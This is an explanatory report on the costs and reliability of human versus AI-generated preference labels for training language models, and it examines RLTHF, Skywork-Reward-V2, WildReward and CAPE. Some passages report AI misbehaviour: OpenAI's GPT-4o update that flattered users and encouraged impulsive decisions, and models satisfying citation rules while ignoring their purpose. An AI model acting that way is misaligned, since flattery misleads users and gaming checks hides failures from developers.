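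SHP was the weakest human dataset, and training on it made all three models worse. Its creators inferred the labels from Reddit votes instead of having annotators compare the answers. They counted a comment as preferred if it had a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post, so a joke could be labeled as preferred over useful advice.

Banerjee and colleagues tried to clean SHP by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post, and pairs where one comment had more than twice the other's score. This didn't solve the problem, which they blame more on the votes than on the topics. The earlier Google study suggests that the comments themselves are also at fault, since neither the original labels nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after a correction for length. Better labels may not help if the comments look nothing like what an assistant should write.

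### How much the comparison can support

The two Georgia Tech researchers who labelled 50 comparisons per task also used those labels to check the judge. It agreed with them 72 and 76 percent of the time on helpfulness and 78 and 66 percent on summaries, about as often as they agreed with each other. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 or 13 percentage points. Both researchers also co-wrote the paper, so they were not an independent sample of readers.

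Another model judge agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 84 percent of helpfulness comparisons but only 66 percent of summary comparisons, so a different judge could have produced quite different summarization scores.

The instructions for judging summaries may also have favoured the synthetic data. They told gpt-oss-20b to consider format and conciseness before content, and models trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92 tokens on average, against 213 for models trained on human-labelled ones. The researchers cite the shorter answers as evidence that the judge wasn't simply rewarding length, which is reasonable for helpfulness, but conciseness was one of the criteria for summaries. Much of the wording of the judging instructions also appeared in the prompt used to label the synthetic summaries, whereas the human labels date from 2020.

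The synthetic helpfulness conversations copied the format and length of Anthropic's data, which also supplied the test. They averaged 180 tokens after filtering, compared with 1,052 for HelpSteer3. Matching the test's format may not be enough to score well on it, because the paper reports that Anthropic's own human-labelled data did worse than HelpSteer3. However, the paper's appendix lists Anthropic's data as used only for evaluation and as a template, so it's unclear how much weight that result deserves.

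The Google study asked people to compare answers from a model trained on synthetic labels directly with answers from one trained on human labels, and they had no clear preference. The budget-matched work did not include this comparison, so the Google study has stronger human evidence, although its models are older and it did not match budgets.

The $1.30 price is also a rough stand-in. It comes from conversations collected between November 2021 and June 2022, in which workers wrote the prompts and usually chose between two answers one to four times, so a single choice could cost as little as 33 cents. At the earlier estimate of $2 to $6 per generalist judgment, a HelpSteer3 pair, which has three to five judgments, would cost $6 to $30, and 10,000 pairs would cost $60,000 to $300,000.

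Banerjee and colleagues tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern, but that range is too narrow to cover these differences. Higher human prices would strengthen the case for synthetic data at small budgets and make the $13,000 crossover on helpfulness much more expensive to reach.

Both sides of the comparison leave out the cost of engineering. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that engineers' time and computing raised the cost of their dataset at least tenfold. A synthetic pipeline needs engineers too. The Georgia Tech team had to write prompts, remove stray introductions such as "Certainly!", and filter out repetitive conversations, discarding about half of the generator's output.

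The experiment also tested only small models and a small generator. A stronger generator might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, or reach the same level at a different cost.

Most importantly for the recurring cost of labels, the models that made the data could already do both tasks. The generator could hold a conversation and summarise a post, and the judge could compare the results. For a new skill such as citing sources, a developer would need a judge that can tell whether a page supports a claim.

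The company in the earlier example paid $60,000 a round to have people judge 5,000 pairs of cited answers. At the Georgia Tech price, 5,000 synthetic pairs would cost about $51. Even if reading the cited pages made them 20 times as expensive, they would cost about $1,000. But the company wouldn't know whether the model judge was any good until it had compared the judge's labels with human ones. Three human judgments on each of 500 test pairs, at the same $4 each, would cost $6,000. This check would cost several times as much as the training data, and might show that the company needed human labels anyway.

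### The human work inside a labelling model

As with the Sheffield team's teacher model, the price of a synthetic example excludes the human work that made the models useful. Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained on human preference labels for helpfulness, and crowdworkers had written many of the harmful prompts. The ten or so principles replaced only one kind of human label.

In the Google study, the PaLM 2 labellers had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. Their labels replaced human labels in reward-model training, but the study still relied on people for other work. People had written the Reddit posts and labelled the original pairs. The researchers also used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task to see which labelling prompts worked best, and collected about 18,000 human ratings to evaluate the finished models.

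Other organisations had post-trained the Georgia Tech generator and judge. The generator also received a human conversation from Anthropic's dataset, or a real Reddit post, as a guide to style and length.

A developer can reasonably leave past costs out of a budget, since the models are available to download and new labels cost about a cent each. But that price holds only for judgments the labelling model can already make. If the developer wants answers that follow a new professional standard, somebody has to write the standard and check that the model applies it correctly. Lee and colleagues also warn that a labelling model can pass on its biases, and they recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

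### Preference pairs in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Developers have moved far from human preference labels, as recent open models from the Allen Institute for AI show. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a method in which four models, drawn at random from a larger pool, answer each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rates each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and a lower-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. For some prompts, one of the answers comes from Tülu itself, so part of the data is on-policy.

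*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's ratings at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or 3.7 cents a prompt. Human labels at $1.30 each would have cost about $352,000. The lower price makes it easier to repeat the process for a new model, although developers still need suitable prompts and a judge they trust.

The same paper proposes leaving out the judge. A small model writes all the preferred answers and an even smaller one writes the rejected answers. The method assumes that the larger model usually writes better answers, and that a language model can learn from the difference even if neither answer is very good. It resembles the Sheffield team's pseudo-labelling, except that both answers come from models. Labels can be wrong because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer.

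*Olmo 3* (2025) applies this idea to reasoning. Training the model to imitate a set of good answers no longer improved it, so the developers paired those answers with clearly worse ones and used DPO to teach the model the difference. The developer has to know which model is better at a task before using it to write the preferred answers. Finding this out costs much less than collecting thousands of individual preferences, but for a new skill it again requires a reliable test.

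Using only two models to write all the answers may also limit the benefit. In one set of tests in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), data from single pairs of models improved results by an average of 0.55 percent across seven benchmarks. Data from a wider range of model pairs raised this to 1.45 percent, but most of the extra gain came from one benchmark.

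## Skywork, RLTHF and WildReward: buying fewer human labels

The Georgia Tech experiment mixed human and synthetic examples by budget and gained nothing, but it didn't choose which examples most needed a person. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that does, called reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. A language model labels every pair, a reward model picks out the labels most likely to be wrong, and people correct those.

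### One round of corrections

Suppose the task is to choose the better of two summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4o labels all the pairs, working from a short description of the task and a list of criteria. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and then use it to score the same pairs. For each pair they calculate

margin = score of the labelled winner − score of the labelled loser

A reward model mostly learns patterns that hold across its training data, so its scores can contradict some of the labels it learned from. If GPT-4o usually preferred accurate summaries but once chose one with an invented detail, the reward model may score the rejected summary higher. The margin, which is the chosen summary's score minus the rejected one's, is then negative, which suggests the label is wrong.

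Next, the researchers sort the pairs by margin and look for two bends in the resulting curve. Above the upper bend, most labels are right. Below the lower one, many are wrong. If the upper bend is at a margin of 2, the pairs are handled like this:

- Above 2, the pairs keep GPT-4o's labels.
- Below −2, a program reverses the labels without asking anyone, because the reward model contradicts them as strongly as it supports the ones above 2.
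- From −2 upwards, people label pairs until they reach the quota for the round.

The next training set combines the human labels with the model labels that have the highest margins. Each human label appears four times so that the model labels don't outweigh it. The researchers leave out a wide band of doubtful pairs in early rounds and a narrower one later. Then they train a new reward model and sort the pairs again.

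They ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset. People labelled 4 percent of that quarter in each round, or 1 percent of the full dataset. The final reward model then labelled everything.

### What "full human annotation" means here

The two datasets were HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness) and OpenAI's TL;DR summaries. The win rates below are for a small Qwen model trained with DPO, compared with the same model after only supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge.

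| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 161,000 | 93,000 |
| Human labels used by RLTHF | 6%, or about 9,700 | 7%, or about 6,500 |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model accuracy with RLTHF | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, as many human labels placed at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
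| Win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF seems to have performed about as well as the complete set of human labels. Its win rate was slightly higher, but with 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

However, this experiment simulated its human annotators. Both datasets already contained human labels, and the researchers looked up the label whenever the method called for a person. They had first edited these labels by training a reward model on all of them and reversing every label it contradicted, which was 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR. They treated the edited labels as the correct answers throughout, so "full human annotation" means the complete set of edited labels.

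Xu and colleagues did this because mistakes in the old labels tend to end up among the hard pairs that RLTHF selects, so the purchased labels would have included an unusually large share of them. Training on the cleaned labels also produced a better model on HH-RLHF, with a win rate of 55.7 percent against 51.0 percent for the originals. But cleaning them required all 161,000 human labels, which a developer starting from nothing wouldn't have.

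The cleaning probably also made the labels easier to predict, because it reversed the ones that didn't fit a reward model. After relabelling the full HH-RLHF dataset, RLTHF reached 91.8 percent accuracy, well above the rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another.

Real annotators would also make more mistakes on hard pairs than on a random sample. If a developer bought five judgments for each hard pair to compensate, labelling 6 percent of the pairs would take 30 percent as many judgments as labelling every pair once. That would still be a large saving, but the study did not measure it.

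### Why corrections help when pooling does not

Placing human labels at random is close to pooling two datasets. If GPT-4o is right about three-quarters of the time, about three in four randomly placed human labels only duplicate GPT-4o's label. RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random placement did on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

Choosing the right pairs was not enough by itself. The researchers ran five rounds starting with labels from GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, and removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

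| Reward model accuracy | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| After five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| With human labels, but no repetition and no removal of doubtful model labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| With the full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

In the third row, people labelled the difficult pairs and accuracy barely changed. The wrong model labels were still in the training data and greatly outnumbered the correct human labels. The human labels made a difference only after the researchers repeated them and removed the conflicting model labels.

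The Georgia Tech mixtures did neither. Their human and synthetic examples also had different prompts and answers, so a human label in one dataset couldn't correct a mistake in the other. In RLTHF, the human label replaces the model's label on the same pair, and the next reward model can apply what it learns from that label to similar pairs. This second effect must be substantial, because accuracy on HH-RLHF rose by about 15 points with human labels on only 6 percent of the pairs. Even if every one of those labels fixed a mistake, they could directly account for at most 6 of those points.

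### Skywork's two stages

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) applied a similar idea to 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Nearly all contained prompts or answers written by language models. A reward model trained on 12 million extra unchecked pairs did no better than one trained on the small set the team started with.

In the first stage, people check a small share of the pairs. A language model first writes notes on each pair, covering the task type, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer needs. Annotators then label the pair. They must use a search engine to check facts and can ask a language model to run code. The team uses these "gold" labels to test the reward model, and trains it on "silver" labels from language models.

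The gold labels also determine which pairs get silver labels next. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice on a gold pair. A program then retrieves k similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

- k = 8 if p is 0.5 or less
- k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p is above 0.5

For each pair that the reward model gets wrong, the program retrieves eight similar pairs. It retrieves fewer when the model gets the pair right: four if the model gives the correct preference a probability of 0.6, and one if it gives 0.95. Several language models then vote on each retrieved pair, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The team ran this loop eight times and collected about a million pairs.

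The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs with no human labeling. It keeps any existing label that matches the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage and sends the other pairs to the language models. Labels must then also match the predictions of another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. About 26 million pairs passed. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86 percent of the labels this filter kept and 92 percent of the ones it reversed.

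The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 percent for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model also produced a better language model than reinforcement learning with the team's older ones.

In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, training on 290,000 of them was enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model. Those 290,000 came from the curated mixture, where models had supplied most of the labels. The result shows that a small amount of carefully checked data can be very effective, but not that a developer could get the same score by buying 290,000 human labels, or produce such pairs without the work that went into the rest of the pipeline.

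### How much human work Skywork needed

Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. They report that fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Over about 39 weeks, that comes to 78,000 to 117,000 annotations and a cost of roughly $8,000 to $82,000.

These figures are compatible only because "fewer than 500,000" is a loose upper limit. At 3,000 a week, 500,000 annotations would take more than three years. The true number is probably nearer 100,000, which also matches the paper's advice that about 100,000 gold pairs are enough. The larger figure may include pairs that annotators discarded as too ambiguous, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

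The price is well below the earlier estimate of $2 to $6 for a generalist's judgment. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay, and annotators spent as little as ten seconds on a pair because language models had already done some of the checking.

Those tools made the labels much more useful. In one test, the reward model initially averaged 71.0 percent. Its average rose by 0.4 points with added pairs that people had checked by reading only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when the checkers had the model's notes, and by 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search and language models. A developer who cuts the time per label to save money may therefore lose most of the benefit.

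Removing people altogether gave worse results. In a separate test of one round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance reached 83.0 percent and one without it reached 74.5 percent. Most of the public pairs already had labels from language models, so checking them again with similar models may have added little.

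Buying fewer human labels doesn't necessarily make the whole project cheap. In a sample budget, the paper assumes $0.01 per pair for the automatic second stage. At that price, 39 million pairs would cost $390,000, several times as much as the human work. The actual cost may have been much lower, because many pairs needed only a quick score from a reward model.

The sample budget also has a mistake. It allots half of its $50,000 to 50,000 gold labels and the other half to 500,000 silver labels at $0.05 each and several million pairs in the second stage. The silver labels alone would cost $25,000, which leaves nothing for those pairs.

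### WildReward: labels from the next message

Chatbot users often reveal what they thought of an answer when they reply to it. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used these replies to train a reward model without paying anyone for preference labels. They took the replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b sorted the replies into five levels. Suppose the chatbot has just given a recipe for Greek salad.

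| The user's next message | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "This is useless" | Explicit rejection | 1 |
| "You left out the olives" | Error correction | 2 |
| "Now write a poem about trains" | Neutral | Dropped |
| "What could I use instead of feta?" | Positive engagement | 3 |
| "Perfect, thank you" | Explicit satisfaction | 4 |

In a sample of 10,000 replies sorted into three broader groups, about 82 percent were neutral, 17 percent negative and only 1 percent positive. To find more positive examples, the researchers also counted a neutral reply as positive if it was within two turns of a positive one and similar in meaning, which added 12,310 examples. In a very small test of 20 of these, the rule held for 90 percent. The final dataset had about 186,000 scored answers.

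Because each answer has its own score, the researchers didn't need pairs or the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model estimates the probabilities that the score is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the final score is 1 plus their sum. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the answer scores 2.8.

The paper compares WildReward with reward models from 2024 and finds it comparable or better, with the top result on two of the benchmarks. The comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2, which came out the year before WildReward and includes a version built on the same language model, Qwen3-8B. The published scores of the two are below.

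| Benchmark | WildReward | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 93.7% |
| RM-Bench, hard section | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 73.4% |

Skywork is ahead of WildReward by seven to ten points on four of the five comparisons. WildReward nearly matches it on the hard section of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. That is a respectable result, given that WildReward used 186,000 examples and Skywork used 26 million.

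WildReward also worked as a training signal. Peng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write eight answers to each prompt during training, used WildReward to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 percent. When the model wrote all its answers before training began, the average rose only to 58.6 percent. They suggest that the stored answers no longer matched what the model was writing, the same problem that leads developers to buy on-policy labels again.

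Reward models also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. A small paid campaign like WebGPT's can't draw on that many people.

### When users reward the wrong thing

Users sometimes complain about an answer that was right. In WildChat, people often responded angrily when the chatbot refused a harmful request. WildReward used gpt-oss-120b to find such cases and correct 572 labels, about 0.3 percent of the dataset. Without this correction, a 4-billion-parameter version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal only 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent with it. The uncorrected version was better at favouring helpful answers to harmless requests, but mainly because it had learned to score refusals of any kind lower.

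A similar problem may have contributed to a failure at OpenAI. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the ratings alone, so the case is a warning about user feedback but doesn't prove that it caused the failure. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more generally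 blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Testing the update on a small number of users didn't catch the problem, because they seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery before release and went ahead because the user data was positive. It has since promised to give more weight to expert testers and to block a release over such problems even when the numbers look good. OpenAI got the user ratings for free, but it still needed paid experts to tell it when users were rewarding the wrong behaviour.

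WildReward could have the same weakness. A user who receives a flattering or confidently wrong answer may reply "Perfect, thank you", and the answer gets a score of 4. The paper's benchmarks mostly test correctness, style and safety, so they might not reveal this.

### What a new skill would still need

The company in the earlier example, which wants to train a model to cite sources, would pay people $60,000 a round to judge 5,000 pairs. With RLTHF, it might hope to have people judge only 6 percent, or 300 pairs, for $3,600. But the RLTHF experiments used between 6,500 and 9,700 human labels, more than the company's entire set of pairs. The researchers also found that using too small a part of a dataset can limit accuracy, and their smallest part, an eighth of TL;DR, still had more than 11,000 pairs. A small project would probably need people to judge much more than 6 percent of its pairs.

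RLTHF can start without human labels, but the language model needs a basic grasp of the task. If it usually prefers the answer with more citations, whether or not they support the claims, the reward model will learn that pattern and treat the correct labels as mistakes. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a few of the most confident labels, fewer than 0.1 percent of the data. A company with 5,000 pairs would need to check a larger share, since 0.1 percent is only five pairs, and someone would still have to write the criteria.

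Skywork's method needs a fresh set of gold labels for a new skill, because these labels guide the language models and train one of the two filters. It also needs a large pool of existing pairs to search. Hou and colleagues found that few pairs exist for answers with citations, so the company would have to generate most of its pairs before curating them.

WildReward needs no paid seed set, but it needs a product that people already use for the skill. Users might complain about a dead link or a missing source. They're much less likely to notice that a real page doesn't support the claim it's cited for, so the company would still have to pay someone to check the citations.

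## CAPE: replacing labels with written rules checked by code

RLTHF and Skywork reduce the number of human labels needed, but teaching a model a new skill still requires some. CAPE (Capability Achievement via Policy Execution), introduced in December 2025, is meant to eliminate them wherever someone can write the requirement as a rule. A program checks the model's answers against the rule, and the results replace preference labels.

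CAPE argues for its method mainly on recurring cost, using citation grounding as an example. A team that has paid for labels to teach a model arithmetic must run a new annotation campaign to teach it to cite sources. With CAPE, the team would write a few new rules and rerun the same software.

### One cited answer, from rule to training example

In CAPE's citation task, the model receives a question and some passages from Wikipedia, and every factual claim in its answer must cite one of them. The rule amounts to this:

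pass = every factual claim has at least one citation, and every citation refers to a supplied document

A person writes the rule in a small language made for the purpose. The rule can count items, compare values, and test whether any or all items meet a condition. It always gives the same result for the same input.

Suppose the model receives two documents about the Forth Bridge in Scotland, one on its history and one on its engineering. It answers: "The bridge opened in 1890 (document 1). It is 2,467 metres long." Code can't apply the rule to sentences directly, so a language model called the extractor first turns the answer into a structured record.

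| Claim | Citation |
|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1890 | Document 1 |
| The bridge is 2,467 metres long | None |

The code checks the record and flags the second claim as breaking the rule. A preference label would show only that someone preferred another answer.

CAPE then corrects the output in one of three ways. If the right value is known, a program inserts it, for example when a model has worked out 7.095 but typed 7.1 into a calculator. If something is missing, a template adds it. In the Forth Bridge example, a template could add "(document 2)" after the length. If the meaning has to change, a language model rewrites as little of the answer as possible. CAPE reports success rates of 99.7 percent for inserting values, 97.3 percent for templates and 94.6 percent for rewrites.

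The extractor then reads the corrected answer and the code checks it again. If the answer passes, it joins the answers that passed the first time in the training set; otherwise, the loop discards it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the collected answers, then starts over with new answers from the updated model. Checking a new answer costs a few cents, so this keeps the data close to on-policy without buying more labels.

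Rules can conflict. For example, citing every claim may make an answer longer than another rule allows. CAPE puts correctness rules first, including those on citations, then safety and organisational rules, then preferences about structure. It orders rules of equal rank by a priority number, then alphabetically by name if the numbers are equal. Applying this order takes no judgment, but somebody had to choose the ranks and priorities.

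The extractor is the weak point because the code checks only the extracted record. If the extractor misses the sentence about the bridge's length, the original answer passes and goes into the training set with its citation still missing. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, warn that inaccurate or incomplete claims undermine any fact-checking that relies on them. Rule-based checkers also sometimes reject answers that are equivalent to the right one, according to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), which recommends that researchers report the extractor and checker version they used.

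### Most of the improvement comes from automatic verdicts

CAPE tests its method on arithmetic with a calculator, code safety and citation grounding. The citation data had 20,000 training examples. These are the shares of answers that broke the citation rules.

| Training | Source of the training signal | Citation violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.7% |
| DPO | Five human annotators per comparison | 13.4% |
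| Constitutional AI, general principles | The model's own criticism | 10.1% |
| Constitutional AI, specific principles | The model's own criticism | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Automatic verdicts as rewards | 6.3% |
| Iterative DPO | Automatic verdicts as preference labels | 6.1% |
| CAPE, open extractor | Automatic verdicts and corrections | 5.8% |
| CAPE, frontier extractor | Automatic verdicts and corrections | 2.6% |

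The two DPO rows are the most useful comparison because the training methods are similar but the labels come from different sources. In Iterative DPO, an answer that passes the check is preferred to one that fails. Violations were 7.3 percentage points lower with these labels than with human ones. Part of that difference may come from collecting fresh answers during training, which the name "Iterative DPO" suggests.

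CAPE with the open extractor did only 0.3 points better than Iterative DPO. Even if the comparison used all 2,500 citation examples kept for validation and testing, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the extractor reduced violations by another 3.2 points. Automatic verdicts therefore account for about two-thirds of the 10.8-point improvement from ordinary DPO to the best version of CAPE.

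Averaged over the three tasks, Iterative DPO had a violation rate of 5.8 percent, and CAPE with the frontier extractor, Claude, had 2.5 percent. The CAPE paper attributes the whole difference to the correction step. That would be right if both methods used the frontier extractor. If Iterative DPO used the open extractor, most of the difference came from using Claude, since CAPE with the open extractor averaged 5.6 percent.

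A developer could also use the checker without training. When the model wrote eight answers to each prompt and a program returned the first that passed every rule, the average violation rate was 4.5 percent. That is lower than CAPE's rate with the open extractor, but answering each question takes about eight times as much computing, so this method makes most sense for a product with few users.

In the version of Constitutional AI with specific principles, the model received instructions with the same content as the coded rules but interpreted them itself. Its citation violation rate was 8.2 percent, compared with 10.1 percent with general principles, so writing down the exact requirement helped even without code to check it.

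The test counts violations of the same kind of rule that CAPE uses in training, while a preference label covers everything an annotator likes or dislikes about an answer. The results therefore don't show that people are worse than a program at noticing missing citations. For a fairer test, researchers would pay people to judge only whether each claim had a citation, and train a model on those labels.

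The lowest figures are also close to the limits of the measurement. The frontier extractor's reported error rate is 3.2 percent, higher than the 2.6 percent of answers in which CAPE found a citation violation. The two percentages may count different things, but if the final test used the same extractor, it could have missed some of the violations the extractor missed during training.

### The cost table doesn't add up

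The author estimates what it would cost to add one skill with 10,000 training examples.

| Item | Human preference labels | CAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | None listed | $2,000–4,000 |
| Annotation | $50,000–150,000 | None listed |
| Running the checks | None listed | $200–400 |
| Computing for training | $8,000–12,000 | $8,000–12,000 |
| Rounds of correction | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Stated total | $80,000–200,000 | $10,000–16,000 |
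| Time | 2–4 months | 1–2 weeks |

The paper's estimate of $50,000 to $150,000 for annotating 10,000 examples is wrong on the paper's own assumptions. At five comparisons per example and $5 to $15 per comparison, the total is $250,000 to $750,000. The stated amount would pay for only one comparison per example.

The total for human labels also doesn't match its listed items, which add up to $58,000 to $162,000 and leave $22,000 to $38,000 unexplained. Repeated training might explain the gap, since one set of labels and three to five training runs would cost $74,000 to $210,000, which is near the stated total. But CAPE's total covers only a single run. On the same basis, it would need to cover one or two, which would raise its upper figure from $16,000 to about $28,000.

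The headline saving of 5 to 20 times comes from comparing opposite ends of the two cost ranges. The cheapest human project costs 5 times as much as the most expensive CAPE project, and the most expensive human project costs 20 times as much as the cheapest CAPE project. Comparing the two low ends gives 8 times, and comparing the two high ends gives 12.5 times.

CAPE's computing cost of $8,000 to $12,000 looks too high. CAPE reports about 36 hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or 288 chip-hours, which implies a price of $28 to $42 per chip-hour. Renting an H100 usually costs a few dollars an hour. At $3 an hour, the training would cost about $860, and CAPE's total would fall to between $3,000 and $5,300.

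The estimated cost of running the checks is probably too low, though this hardly affects the result. Extraction costs $0.02 to $0.04 per answer, or $200 to $400 for 10,000 answers. But the loop produces and checks new answers on each pass through the data, and the experiments used three passes, which brings the cost to $600 to $1,200, plus the cost of checking corrected answers a second time.

Most of these corrections make CAPE look even cheaper next to human labels, but the paper's label prices are high. At the earlier estimate of $2 to $6 for a generalist's judgment, three judgments on each of 10,000 examples would cost $60,000 to $180,000, close to the annotation figure in the table. The table's details are unreliable, but a checking program does cost far less than a crowd of annotators for requirements suited to automated checking.

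### Paying once for a rule or every time for a label

Human labels cost money for every example, while most of the cost of a rule comes before the first example. The number of examples at which the two cost the same is

break-even = cost of writing the rule / (label cost per example − checking cost per example)

The company in the earlier example pays three people $4 each to judge a pair of cited answers, or $12 a pair. If a rule costs $4,000 to write and three rounds of checks cost $0.12 per example, the rule becomes cheaper than labeling after about 340 pairs, and the company had planned to label 5,000 in each round.

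The company should also test the checker. Having three people examine 500 answers at the same $4 a judgment would add $6,000 and raise the break-even point to about 840 pairs. If the company only wants its model to include citations, the rule and the test would together cost about $10,000, still a small part of the $100,000 it budgeted for one round.

CAPE's clearest advantage over human labels is that its rules can be reused to check a new model's answers. A stored preference only compares two answers from an old model, so it can't be used to judge new ones. CAPE reports that a set of arithmetic rules, written in three days, has since checked more than 50,000 examples over several training runs.

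The cost table leaves out AI feedback, which is CAPE's closest competitor. The Georgia Tech team paid one or two cents for each synthetic pair. CAPE's extraction costs two to four cents per answer, so even after someone has written the rules, applying them is no cheaper than using a model judge. A better reason to use rules is that they show exactly what the model did wrong and that a developer can inspect or change them.

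### How often rules need more human work

The CAPE paper calls writing rules a one-time cost, but also lists changing requirements among the method's limitations. Laws, products and working practices change, and an outdated rule will train the model to do the wrong thing. In a test based on a hospital's list of approved drugs, 12.3 percent of answers violated the list with prompts alone, compared with 1.1 percent after CAPE. Each time the hospital changes its list, somebody has to update the data the rule uses, run the checks again and retrain the model, though this is much less work than another annotation campaign.

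Other requirements depend on meaning, such as whether an argument is sound. For these, CAPE uses a trained verifier instead of code. The verifier is a model that scores answers against written criteria. Experts first label 500 to 1,000 examples for each verifier, and if their agreement isn't above a kappa of 0.7, the criteria are revised.

Even at the paper's price of $5 to $15 a judgment, having two experts label each of those examples would cost $5,000 to $30,000. That is more than the cost table's total allowance for writing rules. The experiments used many more labels. Experts annotated 3,000 examples for soundness of argument, 2,500 for mathematical proofs and 2,500 for correct code. Agreement on code was 0.68, slightly below the paper's own threshold.

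Coded rules did little to improve reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, they raised the average score for soundness of argument from 0.54 to 0.56, while DPO with human labels raised it to 0.62. The rules added only 0.01 on proofs and 0.01 on code.

### A citation can be present and wrong

CAPE's citation rules check that a claim has a citation and that the cited document is one of those supplied. They don't check whether the document supports the claim, which depends on meaning. An answer that says the Forth Bridge opened in 1980 and cites document 1 would pass even if document 1 gives the year as 1890. The 2.6 percent violation rate therefore doesn't measure how often the sources supported the answers.

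The correction step could make citations worse. In the earlier example, the missing reference should have pointed to document 2. If the template had inserted document 1, the corrected answer would have passed the check and the model would have learned from it. Choosing the right document requires reading both, which is the work annotators did for WebGPT and GopherCite.

A model can also satisfy the rule by citing the same document for every sentence or by making fewer factual claims, since an answer with no factual claims has no missing citations. CAPE acknowledges that models may satisfy a rule while ignoring its purpose, and suggests writing rules for more requirements and adding preference training.

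A developer could write stricter rules, like GopherCite's automatic check on quotations. For the Forth Bridge, a rule could require the year in the claim to appear in the cited document. This would catch 1980. But if the document mentioned both the year construction began, 1882, and the year the bridge opened, the rule would also pass an answer that gave 1882 as the opening date. It would fail a correct answer that converted metres into feet. More rules would help with such cases, but someone would have to write and test each one.

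CAPE claims that its citation rules will work for any system that answers from retrieved documents. Code can check any such system against the rules, but the system's users may not want what the rules require. Ando and Harada studied where readers want citations, whereas a rule that requires one for every factual claim decides this without asking any readers.

### What an agreement of 0.98 means

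CAPE argues that many requirements seem subjective only because nobody has stated the context. For example, replacing "recommend a suitable drug" with "recommend only drugs on this hospital's list" removes the room for disagreement. As evidence, it reports that agreement between annotators rose from a kappa of 0.42 to 0.98 after the requirements were made explicit.

In the second case, however, the annotators agreed because they were all reporting the same verdict from a program. They would have agreed almost perfectly even if that verdict had been wrong. The experiment shows that the program's verdicts are easy to read and repeat, but not that the rule captured what the annotators had originally disagreed about.

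The same caution applies to the consistency tests. Across 10,000 answers, the code never returned different verdicts for the same answer, and five runs of the extractor agreed 99.6 percent of the time. An extractor that always misses the same kind of claim would do equally well on these tests.

The point about context is still useful, because a company can save money by asking people to judge only the requirements that call for taste, not those it can state exactly. The CAPE paper estimates that 89 percent of problems in deployed systems involve requirements that can be stated exactly, but the figure comes from the author's own case studies, and elsewhere the paper applies it to deployment requirements in general.

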